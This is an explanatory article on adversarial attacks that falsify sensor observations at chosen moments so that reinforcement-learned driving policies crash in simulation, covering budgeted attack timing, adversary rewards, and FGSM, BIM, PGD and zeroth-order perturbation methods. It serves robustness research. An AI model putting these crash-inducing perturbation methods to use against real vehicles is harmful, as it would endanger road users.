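# Timed adversarial attacks that make reinforcement-learned driving policies crash

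## Learned driving policies and how false inputs mislead them

A driving policy is the part of a self-driving system that turns a description of the traffic into a command, such as braking or accelerating. Engineers can write the policy by hand as a set of rules, or they can use deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network by trial and error in a simulator. A network trained this way can drive well and still react badly to small errors in its input. An adversarial attack exploits this weakness by deliberately falsifying the input so that the network, working as trained, issues a dangerous command.

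Suppose a car is about to turn left at a junction without lights, and an oncoming car is too close to cut in front of. Given correct data, the driving policy brakes. If an attacker alters the data so that the oncoming car appears a little further off and a little slower than it is, the policy accelerates and the car turns without enough room. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this kind of failure in simulation, with a car that should brake through the turn but speeds up at the last moment on falsified data and collides.

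Computed attacks are rarely as easy to interpret as a phantom gap. The usual methods change all the input numbers slightly at once, in whatever directions change the output most, and the resulting false picture may not resemble any mistake a human driver would make.

### How a policy learns to drive

Reinforcement learning divides driving into time steps. At each step, the state of the traffic is every vehicle's position, speed and heading. The policy receives an observation, the part of the state that sensors and software pass on, and returns an action, here pressing the accelerator or the brake. The simulator then advances the traffic by one time step and returns a reward, a number that scores what just happened. An episode is one run, from the start of the manoeuvre until the car finishes it, crashes or runs out of time.

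Papers in this field often use "state" for what is strictly an observation. The distinction matters for attacks on the input because they change the observation but not the state, which includes the actual position of an oncoming car.

Training searches for the policy, written π, that collects the most reward over a whole episode and not merely at the next step. The quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

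the expected sum of the rewards rₜ, where the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, shrinks each reward a little more the later it arrives. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, use γ = 0.99, so a reward 30 steps away still counts for about 74% of an immediate one. A value function forecasts this sum. V(s) is the discounted reward to expect from state s onward under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the same forecast on the assumption that the next action is a. Where the reward includes a penalty for crashing, a sharp drop in value is a sign that a crash has become likely.

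Most victim policies in this literature are trained with one of three algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) learns only from recent driving by the current policy and limits how much each update can change that policy. SAC (soft actor-critic) also learns from stored older experience and adds a bonus for varied actions to maintain exploration. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) reuses stored experience too, but its policy outputs one fixed action for each observation. To avoid overestimating values, it uses the lower of two value estimates.

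Once training ends, the network's parameters stay fixed. The attacks come after that point, against a finished policy, which is then the victim policy.

### The left-turn test in SUMO

Much of the evidence comes from a single test in *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024). The test runs in SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), a simulator that moves vehicles through a road network and reports their positions and speeds as numbers. The policy under attack must take a car through a left turn at a junction without traffic lights while other cars arrive with a probability of 0.5 per second.

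The observation is a list of 26 numbers. Two are the speed and heading of the policy's own car. The other 24 give the distance, bearing, speed and direction of travel of six neighbours within 200 metres: the nearest car ahead, behind, front left, rear left, front right and rear right. The output is one number between −1 and 1, which the simulator multiplies by 7.6 m/s² to get the acceleration; negative values brake. The policy does not steer, so it can only make mistakes in speed. The top speed is 15 m/s (54 km/h), and an episode lasts at most 30 steps.

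The reward at each step is

r = v/15 − c,

where v is the car's speed in m/s and c is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. The penalty looks oddly small, since a crash costs no more than a single step at top speed earns. What makes crashing expensive is that it ends the episode. A car travelling at 13 m/s earns about 0.87 per step, so a collision halfway through forfeits some 13 points of future reward. The numbers in *Less is More* bear this out: the SAC policy collected 27.3 points per episode when nobody interfered and about 15 under the timed attack.

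Wei and colleagues use the same turn with the same limits. So do Fan, Lei and Chang in *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), and they add a second scenario in which the car merges from a ramp onto a main road. All these studies come from one group at Beijing Jiaotong University. The left turn itself is also used more widely as a hard case for learned driving. For example, *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes it among four SUMO scenarios.

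Papers that use the same test may still attack different policies. With no attack, the PPO policy crashed in 10% of episodes in *Less is More*, in 2% in *Sharpening the Spear* and in none in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*. The policy in *Less is More* was also trained for only 12,000 steps, or about 400 full-length episodes. A collision rate under attack therefore depends on the policy as well as the attack, and rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

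Driving in CARLA, a simulator with three-dimensional towns, is harder. In the experiments in *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026), the policy receives a colour image from a front-facing camera, the car's speed and its planned waypoints, and outputs both steering and throttle. Episodes run for up to 50 steps in dense traffic and clear weather. Training took 440,000 steps for the PPO policy and 235,000 for the SAC policy.

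The choice of simulator affects what an attack would require in a real car. Someone could conceivably influence a camera image from the roadside. The SUMO results cover only the decision-making component, whose 26 input numbers are what a perception system would produce from its cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging). To alter those numbers, an attacker would have to get inside the car's software or fool the perception system into making exactly the desired errors.

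### Perturbations, access and points of entry

A perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change δ to the observation o, so the policy receives o′ = o + δ instead of o. Researchers limit the size of the change with a bound ε. In the SUMO studies, none of the observation's 26 numbers may shift by more than ε in either direction, which is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Typical values of ε in these studies run from 0.01 to 0.1. They have no unit, and their physical size depends on how the inputs are scaled. If the distance input is scaled from 0 to 1 over the 200-metre range, an ε of 0.05 can misplace a car by up to 10 metres. If the speed input is scaled from 0 to 1 for speeds up to 15 m/s, the same ε can misstate a speed by up to 0.75 m/s. Ten metres is a large error at a junction, so "small perturbation" is best read as a technical term.

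The results depend heavily on this bound. Fan and colleagues, in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked a set of policies at every time step. Their SAC policies completed the turn in 99.2% of episodes at ε = 0.01, 35.4% at ε = 0.03 and 6.5% at ε = 0.05.

Attacks also depend on what the attacker knows about the victim policy. With white-box access, an attacker has the policy's parameters and can compute its gradients, which measure how the output responds to a slight change in each input. With black-box access, the attacker has neither and can at most record the policy's inputs and outputs. *Less is More* describes its attack as black-box because the adversary obtains only the victim policy's observations and actions. However, it computes the perturbations with two gradient methods, which need the gradients of the victim policy or of a stand-in for it. The attack by Xiong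 and Chang fits the label better because it replaces current sensor data with older data from the same drive, which takes no gradients. Its adversary does, however, receive the action that the victim policy would have chosen on correct data.

An attacker can also overwrite the action after the policy has produced it, instead of falsifying the observation. Fan and colleagues include this attack in *Less is More* for comparison, because a forced action always takes effect, while a false observation sometimes fails to produce the intended action. They consider it unrealistic in most practical settings because it requires deeper privileges in the vehicle.

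Another approach is to change the car's surroundings rather than tamper with its electronics. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021), the adversary is a car that learns to turn left at an intersection in a way that makes two other cars, whose policies stay fixed, collide or leave the road. In *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, He, Huang and Lv (2024) train a driving policy against an adversary that produces one disturbance to the observed state and a separate one to the way the environment responds. Attackers can also place printed patches in a camera's view. Fan, Wei and colleagues regard such physical attacks as costly to deploy and sensitive to conditions, which helps explain why so much of the research alters data inside a simulator.

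### Early attacks on game-playing policies

Attacks on learned policies began with video games. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) altered the screen images fed to networks that had learned to play four Atari games. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more, although storing the image in the ordinary 8-bit format would erase a change that small. In a Pong example that instead allowed large changes to a few pixels, the best perturbation added a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the shot. A black-box attack, in which the researchers computed perturbations on a separately trained policy and applied them to the victim, also worked but was weaker.

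A concurrent and independent study, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), likewise found a Pong policy easy to fool, and noted that Huang and colleagues had perturbed every frame. Most of the effort in attacking a car at every step is wasted, although this is the obvious first approach.

### Why the moment matters

A car travelling at 15 m/s needs about two seconds and 15 metres to stop under full braking at 7.6 m/s². If a false observation makes the policy accelerate briefly 60 metres before the junction, the policy can still correct the mistake once it receives accurate data, but ten metres from the path of an oncoming car it no longer has room to do so. A critical moment is a time step at which a wrong action is likely to lead to a collision, as in the second case.

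For the left turn, *Less is More* places these moments in the few seconds when the car crosses the junction. *Sharpening the Spear* also identifies the crossing as often the best time to attack, because traffic is most changeable there. Fan, Wei and colleagues followed several policies through one test episode with ε = 0.05. During the first ten steps, before the junction, the attack shifted the SAC policy's actions a good deal but caused no crash at that stage. The collisions happened at around steps 15 to 20, while the cars were crossing.

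In the same episode, the adversary was attacking continuously, and Fan, Wei and colleagues attribute the crashes to many small errors adding up rather than to one fatal command. Errors accumulate because each action changes the state from which the next step begins. A car that spends one second accelerating at 3 m/s² when it should have been braking at 5 m/s² ends that second 8 m/s too fast and 4 metres too far forward. If the attacker then stops, the policy receives accurate data about a situation it would not have got into by itself and may have met only rarely in training. The best moment to attack can therefore come somewhat before the moment of greatest danger.

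A policy's sensitivity at a single step is therefore a poor guide to whether it will crash. Fan, Wei and colleagues measured how much small changes to isolated observations altered each policy's action, and TD3 appeared the steadiest of the methods they compared with their own. But under the multi-step attack at ε = 0.05, TD3 policies completed about 5% of their turns.

Danger is concentrated partly because of how the test is designed. An episode has at most 30 steps and one junction, so it has one dangerous stretch. A longer drive would have several, at irregular intervals, but at most moments a brief wrong command would still do no lasting harm. Researchers reflect this in their experiments by giving the adversary an attack budget, Γ, the maximum number of steps per episode at which it may act. Wei and colleagues set Γ to five.

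## The attack as a sequential decision problem

An adversary with a budget of five attacks must decide when to use them and what false observation to supply each time. These decisions depend on one another because an early attack changes the car's speed and position, which affects how much harm a later attack can do. In *Less is More*, Fan and colleagues state the whole task as one optimisation problem and then convert it into a form suited to reinforcement learning.

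### The optimisation problem

At each step t, the adversary chooses a variable xₜ, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for waiting, and a perturbation δₜ. Over an episode of at most T steps, the task is to

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r̄ₜ ]

subject to

- o′ₜ = oₜ + xₜδₜ
- ‖δₜ‖∞ ≤ ε
- xₜ ∈ {0, 1}
- Σₜ xₜ ≤ Γ

Here r̄ₜ is the adversary's reward, which can differ from the driving policy's reward rₜ. Under the first condition, the driving policy receives the true observation when the adversary waits and the falsified one when it attacks. The last condition is the attack budget.

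This is a mixed-integer problem, because the xₜ are whole numbers while the δₜ vary continuously. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the formulation for policies that play Atari games. That version minimises the victim's total reward and puts no explicit bound on the size of δₜ. Fan and colleagues added the bound ε and gave the adversary a reward of its own.

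The whole-number variables are what make the problem awkward. A computer can improve a perturbation by small adjustments, but xₜ can only jump between 0 and 1, so the search has to compare whole schedules. With 30 steps and at most five attacks, the number of schedules is

1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 + 27,405 + 142,506 = 174,437,

where the terms count the ways to place zero, one, two, three, four and five attacks. Doubling the budget to ten raises the total to about 53 million, and removing the limit raises it to 2³⁰, or just over a billion. These figures cover timing alone. In the left-turn test, a schedule with five attacks still leaves 130 continuous numbers to choose, 26 for each false observation.

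Evaluating 174,437 schedules takes far longer than listing them, because traffic arrives at random and each schedule needs many simulated episodes to yield a reliable average. At 100 episodes per schedule, a single choice of perturbations requires more than 17 million episodes. A fixed schedule is also a poor plan, because attacking at steps 14, 15 and 17 may work for one pattern of oncoming cars and fail when the next car arrives two seconds later.

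The adversary would do better with a rule that reacts to the traffic than with a fixed schedule. There are far more such rules than schedules, but the best rule can be easier to compute. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) showed this in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* for a related problem, in which a planner prepares for the worst case in a system that can depart from its expected behaviour a limited number of times. If the departures must be fixed in advance, finding the planner's best policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. If they can depend on what has happened so far, the planner can compute the best policy by working backwards from the last step.

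### Why a fixed victim makes the problem easier

A Markov decision process is a sequential decision problem in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Reinforcement learning assumes that its problems have this form, at least approximately.

The attack is a sequential decision problem because the victim policy no longer learns. The policy always responds to a given observation with the same action, or with the same probabilities over actions. The adversary can therefore treat it as part of the environment, like the other cars.

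Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, worked this out for an adversary that sees the true state s and passes a false state s̄ to the victim, within a distance ε of the true one. The probability that the next state is s′ is then

P̄(s′ | s, s̄) = Σₐ π(a | s̄) P(s′ | s, a).

The false state appears only in the first factor, the probability that the victim chooses action a. The second factor, which describes how the world responds, uses the true state. For example, a car may accelerate because it perceives a gap that does not exist, but the outcome depends on the real oncoming vehicle.

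An adversary that knows the victim and the dynamics can solve this process with standard planning methods. An adversary that knows neither can learn an attack by trial and error if it can observe the states and its own rewards. Russo and Proutiere also did not fix the adversary's reward, so its goal can be to minimise the victim's reward, steer the system towards chosen states, or make a controller waste energy.

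Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the setting the name state-adversarial Markov decision process. They write B(s) for the set of false states that the adversary may present when the true state is s. For a fixed victim policy, the lowest value that any adversary can force satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ].

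This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the next reward and the value of the next state. It takes a minimum over false observations, where the usual version takes a maximum over the agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying the equation repeatedly converges to the correct values. They also proved that a best adversary exists under standard conditions and that it never needs to randomise.

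Unlike the attacker, a defender that acts only on its current observation may have no policy that is best from every starting state under attack. This happens in an example with three states. The policy that is best without interference is worth 100 from every state, but an adversary that misreports the state reduces this to zero. A policy that tosses a coin in every state is worth 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores its input.

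A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), shows that the weakness does not come from neural networks alone. The researchers computed an exact policy, stored in a table, for crossing a grid to a target while avoiding traps. The policy always reached the target when it was not attacked, but an adversary that could misreport its position by one cell repeatedly drove it into a trap.

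The same reasoning applies when the attacker can alter the state, action and reward as well as the observation. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) split each time step into four stages, one for each kind of interference, and show that the attacker still faces a Markov decision process. If the original problem is finite, the size of the attacker's problem grows only polynomially with the sizes of the original problem and the victim's policy.

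These results hold only under conditions that the driving experiments meet in part. The victim must not change during the attack, and any memory it keeps of earlier observations must count as part of the state. The adversary must also observe the full state. In the left-turn test, it receives only the 26 numbers the victim observes, which do not include the distance to the junction. Two different situations can therefore look the same to the adversary, so the proof that a best attack can depend only on the current state no longer strictly applies.

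### Adding the budget

Zhang and colleagues, like Russo and Proutiere, allow an attack at every step. When the number of attacks is limited, what can happen next depends on how many remain as well as on the traffic. At the same junction with the same cars, an adversary with four attacks left has options that an adversary with none lacks.

The remedy is to add the number of remaining attacks, nₜ, to the state. It starts at Γ and falls by one with each attack. In *Timing is Everything*, Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022) did the same for agents that may act only a limited number of times. Their examples came from finance and fuel-saving driving, and none came from security. They proved that adding the counter makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process again, and that the best policy depends on the original state and the counter.

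For an adversary, let Wₜ(s, n) be the highest expected reward it can still collect from step t onward, in state s with n attacks left. It compares two options:

- **Wait:** E[ r̄ₜ + γWₜ₊₁(s′, n) ], where the victim takes the action π(o).
- **Attack:** the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of E[ r̄ₜ + γWₜ₊₁(s′, n − 1) ], where the victim takes the action π(o + δ).

Wₜ(s, n) is the larger of the two. With no attacks left, the attacker can only wait, and W is zero once the episode is over. Mannor and colleagues derived a recursion with the same structure, in which nature either behaves as expected and keeps its d permitted departures, or departs and has d − 1 left.

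The recursion accounts for what the adversary could gain by saving an attack for later. This value is never negative, because the adversary can leave the attack unused. Attacking is worthwhile when the gain from the false observation exceeds the value of waiting. Towards the end of the episode that value falls to zero, and the adversary should then use a remaining attack for any improvement.

*Less is More* gives the adversary the victim's observation, the number of remaining attacks and the action that the victim would take on correct data. If the victim is deterministic, the observation already determines this action, but supplying it means that the adversary does not have to learn to predict it.

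The counter adds little to the size of the problem, since a budget of five only multiplies the number of states by six. The observation adds far more. Even if each of its 26 numbers could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁶ combinations, far too many for a table. Researchers therefore train a neural network to approximate the solution. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, a study of optimal attacks, warns that this approach can find the best adversary in theory but may become intractable when the state space is large. If a trained adversary causes crashes in 80% of episodes, then the best attack does at least that well, apart from sampling error, but a victim that withstands a trained adversary may still be vulnerable to a better one.

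Choosing 26 perturbation values at every attack would make learning even harder. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan and colleagues have the adversary choose a target action instead, and a separate routine looks for a perturbation that produces it. This loses little, because Russo and Proutiere showed that, for a deterministic victim, the value of a false observation to an adversary minimising the victim's reward depends only on the true state and the action that the observation produces. The same holds when the adversary is rewarded for collisions, since a false observation can cause a crash only by changing the car's action. In the left-turn test the action is a single number, so the adversary picks one acceleration from the range that perturbations within ε can produce.

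### A worked example

Suppose an episode has three steps, and the car never crashes unless the adversary attacks. An attack causes a crash with probability 0.05 at step 1, 0.60 at step 2 and 0.30 at step 3. Assume for now that a failed attack has no lasting effect. The adversary receives a reward of 1 for a crash, without discounting, so W is the probability of a crash.

The calculation begins at the end. At step 3, a remaining attack is worth 0.30. An adversary that reaches step 2 with one attack left can wait, for 0.30, or attack, for 0.60, so it should attack. With two left, attacking at step 2 gives

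0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.72,

because the car survives the first attack with probability 0.40 and then faces the second.

At step 1, an adversary with one attack should wait, because attacking gives a 0.05 chance of a crash and waiting gives 0.60. An adversary with two attacks should also wait, then attack at steps 2 and 3. This gives a 0.72 chance of a crash, compared with 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.62 if it attacks at step 1.

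Now suppose that a failed attack at step 1 leaves the car too fast and too far forward, so that an attack at step 2 succeeds with probability 0.80 instead of 0.60. Attacking at steps 1 and 2 then gives

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.81.

| Steps attacked | Crash probability if attacks do not interact | Crash probability if step 1 prepares step 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
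| 1 and 2 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Someone who scored each step separately would still pick steps 2 and 3, because step 1 has by far the lowest score. Attacking at step 1 is useful only if the adversary also attacks at step 2. That plan is better once the first attack raises the probability at step 2 above about 0.705, the point at which both plans give 0.72. An adversary with a single attack should ignore step 1 in either case, so the decision has to depend on the remaining budget.

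A forecast that leaves out later attacks can undervalue an early one. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) describes a "myopic" attack that alters the agent's actions directly. At each step, it chooses the change that most reduces the total reward from then on, assuming that the agent acts undisturbed afterwards. In the example, this forecast would still give an attack at step 1 a value of 0.05. The recursion gives it a value of 0.81 when a second attack is available, because Wₜ₊₁ includes the best use of the remaining budget.

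### Rewarding collisions

The simplest reward for an adversary is the victim's own reward with the sign reversed, r̄ = −r. Zhang and colleagues used it in 2021 to attack simulated walking robots. An earlier attack had only stopped the robots, but an adversary trained on the negated reward made them move in the opposite direction.

A driving reward combines safety with other aims. In the left-turn test, which also rewards speed, an uneventful episode at 13 m/s earns about 26 points. A victim that crashes halfway through earns about 12, and one that stands still throughout earns none. An attack scored by negated reward therefore does much better by keeping the car stationary than by making it crash.

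In *Less is More*, Fan and colleagues reject the negated reward because it may lead the adversary to concentrate on slowing the car. This objection is strongest against continuous attacks. Five attacks cannot hold a car still for 30 steps, and the victim would lose perhaps five or six points from a few seconds' delay, compared with about 14 from a crash halfway through. But an adversary that rarely causes a crash, as is likely early in training, could still earn more by reliably braking the car.

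Their adversary instead receives a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 for anything else. A collision ends the episode, so the adversary can receive this reward only once, and its expected total reward without discounting equals the collision rate. Discounting favors earlier crashes. With γ = 0.99, a 90% chance of a crash at step 10 is worth 0.81, while a 95% chance at step 25 is worth only 0.74, so the adversary would prefer the earlier crash even though it is less likely.

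Because the reward is so simple, a gentle bump scores the same as a crash at full speed, and a near miss scores zero. The adversary also receives no signal until a collision occurs, which makes learning slow.

The choice between the two rewards determines whether the game is zero-sum or general-sum. Setting r̄ = −r makes it zero-sum, because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A collision reward makes it general-sum, meaning the players' rewards need not cancel out. The adversary then earns zero whether the car completes its turn quickly or waits at the junction until time runs out, although the victim's reward differs greatly between the two outcomes.

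When the victim is fixed, only the adversary makes decisions, and "zero-sum" and "general-sum" just describe how the two rewards relate. The distinction matters more when both sides learn. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan and colleagues use a general-sum game to train a more robust driving policy. They argue that a zero-sum adversary may reduce the victim's efficiency or comfort instead of causing collisions. The zero-sum form is still useful because, as Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out, the best adversary under negated reward sets a lower bound on the victim's expected reward under any permitted attack. A collision-only adversary provides no comparable bound for delays or comfort.

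### Crashes that would have happened anyway

Some victim policies crash even without an attack. In a version of the left-turn test with lighter traffic, where cars arrive with a probability of 0.3 per second, the PPO policy in *Less is More* crashed in 32% of episodes with no attack and in 78% under one version of the timed attack. If the episodes that crashed with no attack would also have crashed under attack, the adversary caused crashes in 46 of every 68 episodes that would otherwise have been safe, a success rate of 68%.

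Rewarding the adversary for every crash does not by itself change which attack is best. The victim's collision rate when it is not attacked is fixed, so the attack that maximises all crashes also maximises the additional crashes caused by the attack. However, rewarding the adversary for crashes it did not cause adds noise to training.

*Sharpening the Spear* changes the reward so that the adversary earns a point only when it launches an attack that results in a collision. Fan and colleagues intend this to exclude crashes caused by the victim's own behaviour. Whether it does depends on the rule for attributing a crash to an attack. If the crash must occur at the same step as the attack, the adversary gets no credit for an early attack whose effects build up. If any earlier attack counts, the adversary can earn the reward by launching an ineffective attack shortly before a crash that would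 have happened anyway. It loses little by doing this, because unused attacks are worth nothing at the end of an episode.

Researchers can apply a stricter test in a simulator. They run the same episode twice from the same random seed, once with the attack and once without, and credit the adversary only if the car crashes with the attack but not without it. This doubles the amount of simulation, but it directly measures whether the attack caused the crash.

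## Computing a false observation that produces a chosen action

Once the adversary has chosen a target action, such as accelerating in front of an oncoming car, a separate routine has to find false inputs that make the victim policy take it. The left-turn studies treat this as a search for the perturbation δ that minimises the squared gap

L(δ) = (a* − π(o + δ))².

Here a* is the target action and π(o + δ) is the action that the victim policy takes on the falsified observation. No entry of δ may exceed ε in absolute value. If no permitted δ produces a*, the search returns the δ that gives the closest action it can find.

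### One step or many

The search follows the gradient of L. By the chain rule,

∇L(δ) = −2 (a* − π(o + δ)) ∇π(o + δ).

The bracket shows whether the action must rise or fall. The last factor, the victim policy's gradient, shows which way to move each input to achieve that.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes this gradient once, at the true observation, and moves every input by the full ε:

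δ = −ε · sign(∇L(0)).

The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. This works well when the limit applies to each input separately, because changing an input with a weak effect still helps a little and doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

FGSM takes the full step no matter how close the target action is. When the action is a single number, as in the left-turn test, the target therefore affects the result only by being above or below the current action. An adversary using FGSM can effectively choose only whether to push the acceleration up or down, as far as one step will take it.

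The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(∇L(δ)), −ε, +ε).

The step size is α, and the clip function returns any entry that has gone past ε to that limit. If the action overshoots the target, the bracketed term in the gradient changes sign and the next step moves the action back toward the target. BIM can therefore produce a mild target action as well as an extreme one. It also works better when the function is curved, since the gradient a short distance away may be quite different from the gradient at the true observation.

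Wei and colleagues run 50 iterations with α = ε/50. Fifty steps of this size can move an input by at most ε, so the clipping has no effect, and an input reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. The formula printed in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* has a plus sign where the formula here has a minus. The plus sign is presumably a misprint, since it would widen the gap and the target action is supposed to guide the perturbation.

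Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses almost the same update as BIM. After each step it moves δ back to the nearest permitted point, which means clipping when each input has a separate limit. PGD usually starts from a random point within the limits, while BIM starts from zero. An attack that has no target and tries to move the action as far as possible from the original needs a random start, because at δ = 0 the squared distance from the original action is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

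*Less is More* compares FGSM and PGD. In one test, the adversary attacked at every step with randomly chosen target actions. FGSM made the SAC policy crash in 47% of episodes and PGD in 39%, and FGSM also caused more crashes for the other three policies tested. This may be because FGSM overshoots, turning a mild target action into a stronger one. But each figure comes from only 100 episodes, and PGD sometimes caused more crashes at other traffic densities. When the adversary learned which actions to target and when to attack, both methods produced collision rates close to those from overwriting the action directly.

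### A linear policy

A policy that is just a weighted sum of its inputs shows where the power of these attacks comes from. Let

π(o) = w₁o₁ + … + w₂₆o₂₆ + b,

where an output of 1 again means 7.6 m/s². Changing input i by δᵢ changes the output by wᵢδᵢ, which is at most ε|wᵢ|. The adversary gets the largest total by moving every input by ε in the direction that its weight indicates:

largest shift = ε (|w₁| + … + |w₂₆|).

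If the weights average 0.5 in size and ε is 0.05, the largest shift in the output is 0.05 × 26 × 0.5 = 0.65, or about 4.9 m/s². The attack works by changing all 26 inputs so that their small effects add up, since changing a single input with a weight of 0.5 would shift the output by only 0.025, or 0.19 m/s².

Random errors mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.5 and each input moves up or down by 0.05 at random, the typical shift is 0.05 × 0.5 × √26 ≈ 0.13, about a fifth of the deliberate shift. A policy that tolerates noisy sensors can therefore still fail when errors of the same size are computed to mislead it.

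Suppose the car is braking gently, with an output of −0.20, and the adversary wants 0.19, an acceleration of about 1.4 m/s². FGSM overshoots to 0.45, or 3.4 m/s². BIM with a step of 0.001 moves the output by 0.013 per iteration and reaches the target after 30 iterations, when it has changed each input by 0.03. If the car is instead braking at 5 m/s², an output of about −0.66, the full perturbation raises the output only to −0.01. The car then coasts instead of braking, but the adversary cannot make it accelerate at that step.

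Near any one observation, a neural network's gradient plays the role of the fixed weights in the linear example, but it changes from one observation to the next. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan and colleagues shifted five isolated observations along the policy's gradient and at right angles to it. The shifts along the gradient changed the action more, as expected from the linear example.

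They also tested random noise drawn from a sphere of radius 0.05, which changed the action of their own hardened policy by no more than 0.15. If the radius is a Euclidean distance, the typical error is only about 0.01 per input. An attack with ε = 0.05 can move all 26 inputs by 0.05 at once, a total distance of about 0.25. The noise would then be about five times smaller than the attack, and the two results alone would not show how much worse a deliberate error is than a random one of the same size.

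### How black-box the attack is

All three methods need ∇π, which is hard to reconcile with *Less is More* describing its attack as black-box. The December 2024 preprint, which preceded a 2025 journal version, gives the perturbation routine the observation, the original action and the target action, but describes no substitute model that FGSM or PGD could use to compute a gradient.

The group's later papers are more explicit about using the victim policy to compute the perturbation. In *Sharpening the Spear*, the perturbation formula takes the policy as an input, although the algorithm listing omits it. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* also passes the policy to the perturbation routine and calls the method gradient-based. Wei and colleagues list the policy among their algorithm's inputs and differentiate through it. On this evidence, the perturbation step is white-box in the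 later papers and very probably in *Less is More* too.

The label does fit the other half of the attack, in which the adversary's own network chooses the moment and the target action. That network learns from observations, actions and crashes and never uses the victim policy's gradients. Needing gradients for only one half of the attack is not a problem for a company testing its own driving policy, because it has the parameters, or in adversarial training, where the defender runs both sides. The distinction matters when someone cites a collision rate as evidence of what an outsider could do, because an outsider would first have to obtain the policy or find a way to attack without its gradients.

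### Attacks without gradients

The term "black-box" covers several kinds of access. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) describes a model that the attacker can query at will, receiving either the final decision or a score for every option. Queries to a commercial service usually cost money, so attackers try to use few. The policy of a moving car is harder to query because it processes only one observation per time step. An attacker who only eavesdrops can record what happened but cannot test hypothetical inputs.

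An attacker who has only recordings of the policy's observations and actions can train a substitute network to imitate it, compute perturbations on that network and apply them to the real policy. The black-box attack by Huang and colleagues on game-playing policies also relied on perturbations transferring from one policy to another.

A newer test gives the substitute much less information. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) attacked a learned traffic-light controller in a SUMO model of a junction in Cologne. The controller receives 16 numbers: the queue length and the waiting time at the head of the queue for each of eight lanes. The attacker saw only the four numbers for one approach road and the signals the controller chose. From two recorded episodes, the substitute learned to predict the controller's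 choice with 79% accuracy, compared with 99% for a substitute given all 16 numbers.

The attack using the poor copy did almost as much harm as the one using the accurate copy. With up to ten fake vehicles per lane, the poor copy raised the average wait from 5.3 to 15.4 seconds, and the accurate copy raised it to 16.7. In a separate comparison under equal restrictions, the average wait was 17.0 seconds when the attacker used the controller's real gradients and 16.4 when the attacker used the substitute.

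The study's simplest attack weakens this support for substitute models. In it, Saleh and colleagues used no model and always reported the longest permitted queue, and the average wait rose to 17.5 seconds. Their attacker could only add vehicles, so the right direction to change the input was known in advance. In the left-turn test, each of the 26 inputs can go up or down, and a substitute has to get the direction right for most of the important ones. The traffic-light result is therefore little evidence of how well a 79% copy of a driving policy would work.

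*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) also uses recordings, in this case of robots behaving safely. It learns three things from them: a model of what counts as safe, a model of how actions change the next observation, and a substitute policy. The first two models identify actions that would lead towards danger, and the substitute policy converts those actions into false observations. The method does not query the victim policy while learning the models or searching for perturbations.

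If the attacker can query the policy, there is no need to imitate it. Zeroth-order methods estimate a gradient from outputs alone. They nudge the input by a small amount μ in a random direction u, observe how a function f changes, and average

(f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ · u

over many directions, up to a scaling factor. Zhang, Azad and colleagues (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms*, applied this to simulated motorway driving. They used only the sign of the estimated gradient, as FGSM does, and minimised the sum of two quantities, the distance from the target action and the size of the perturbation.

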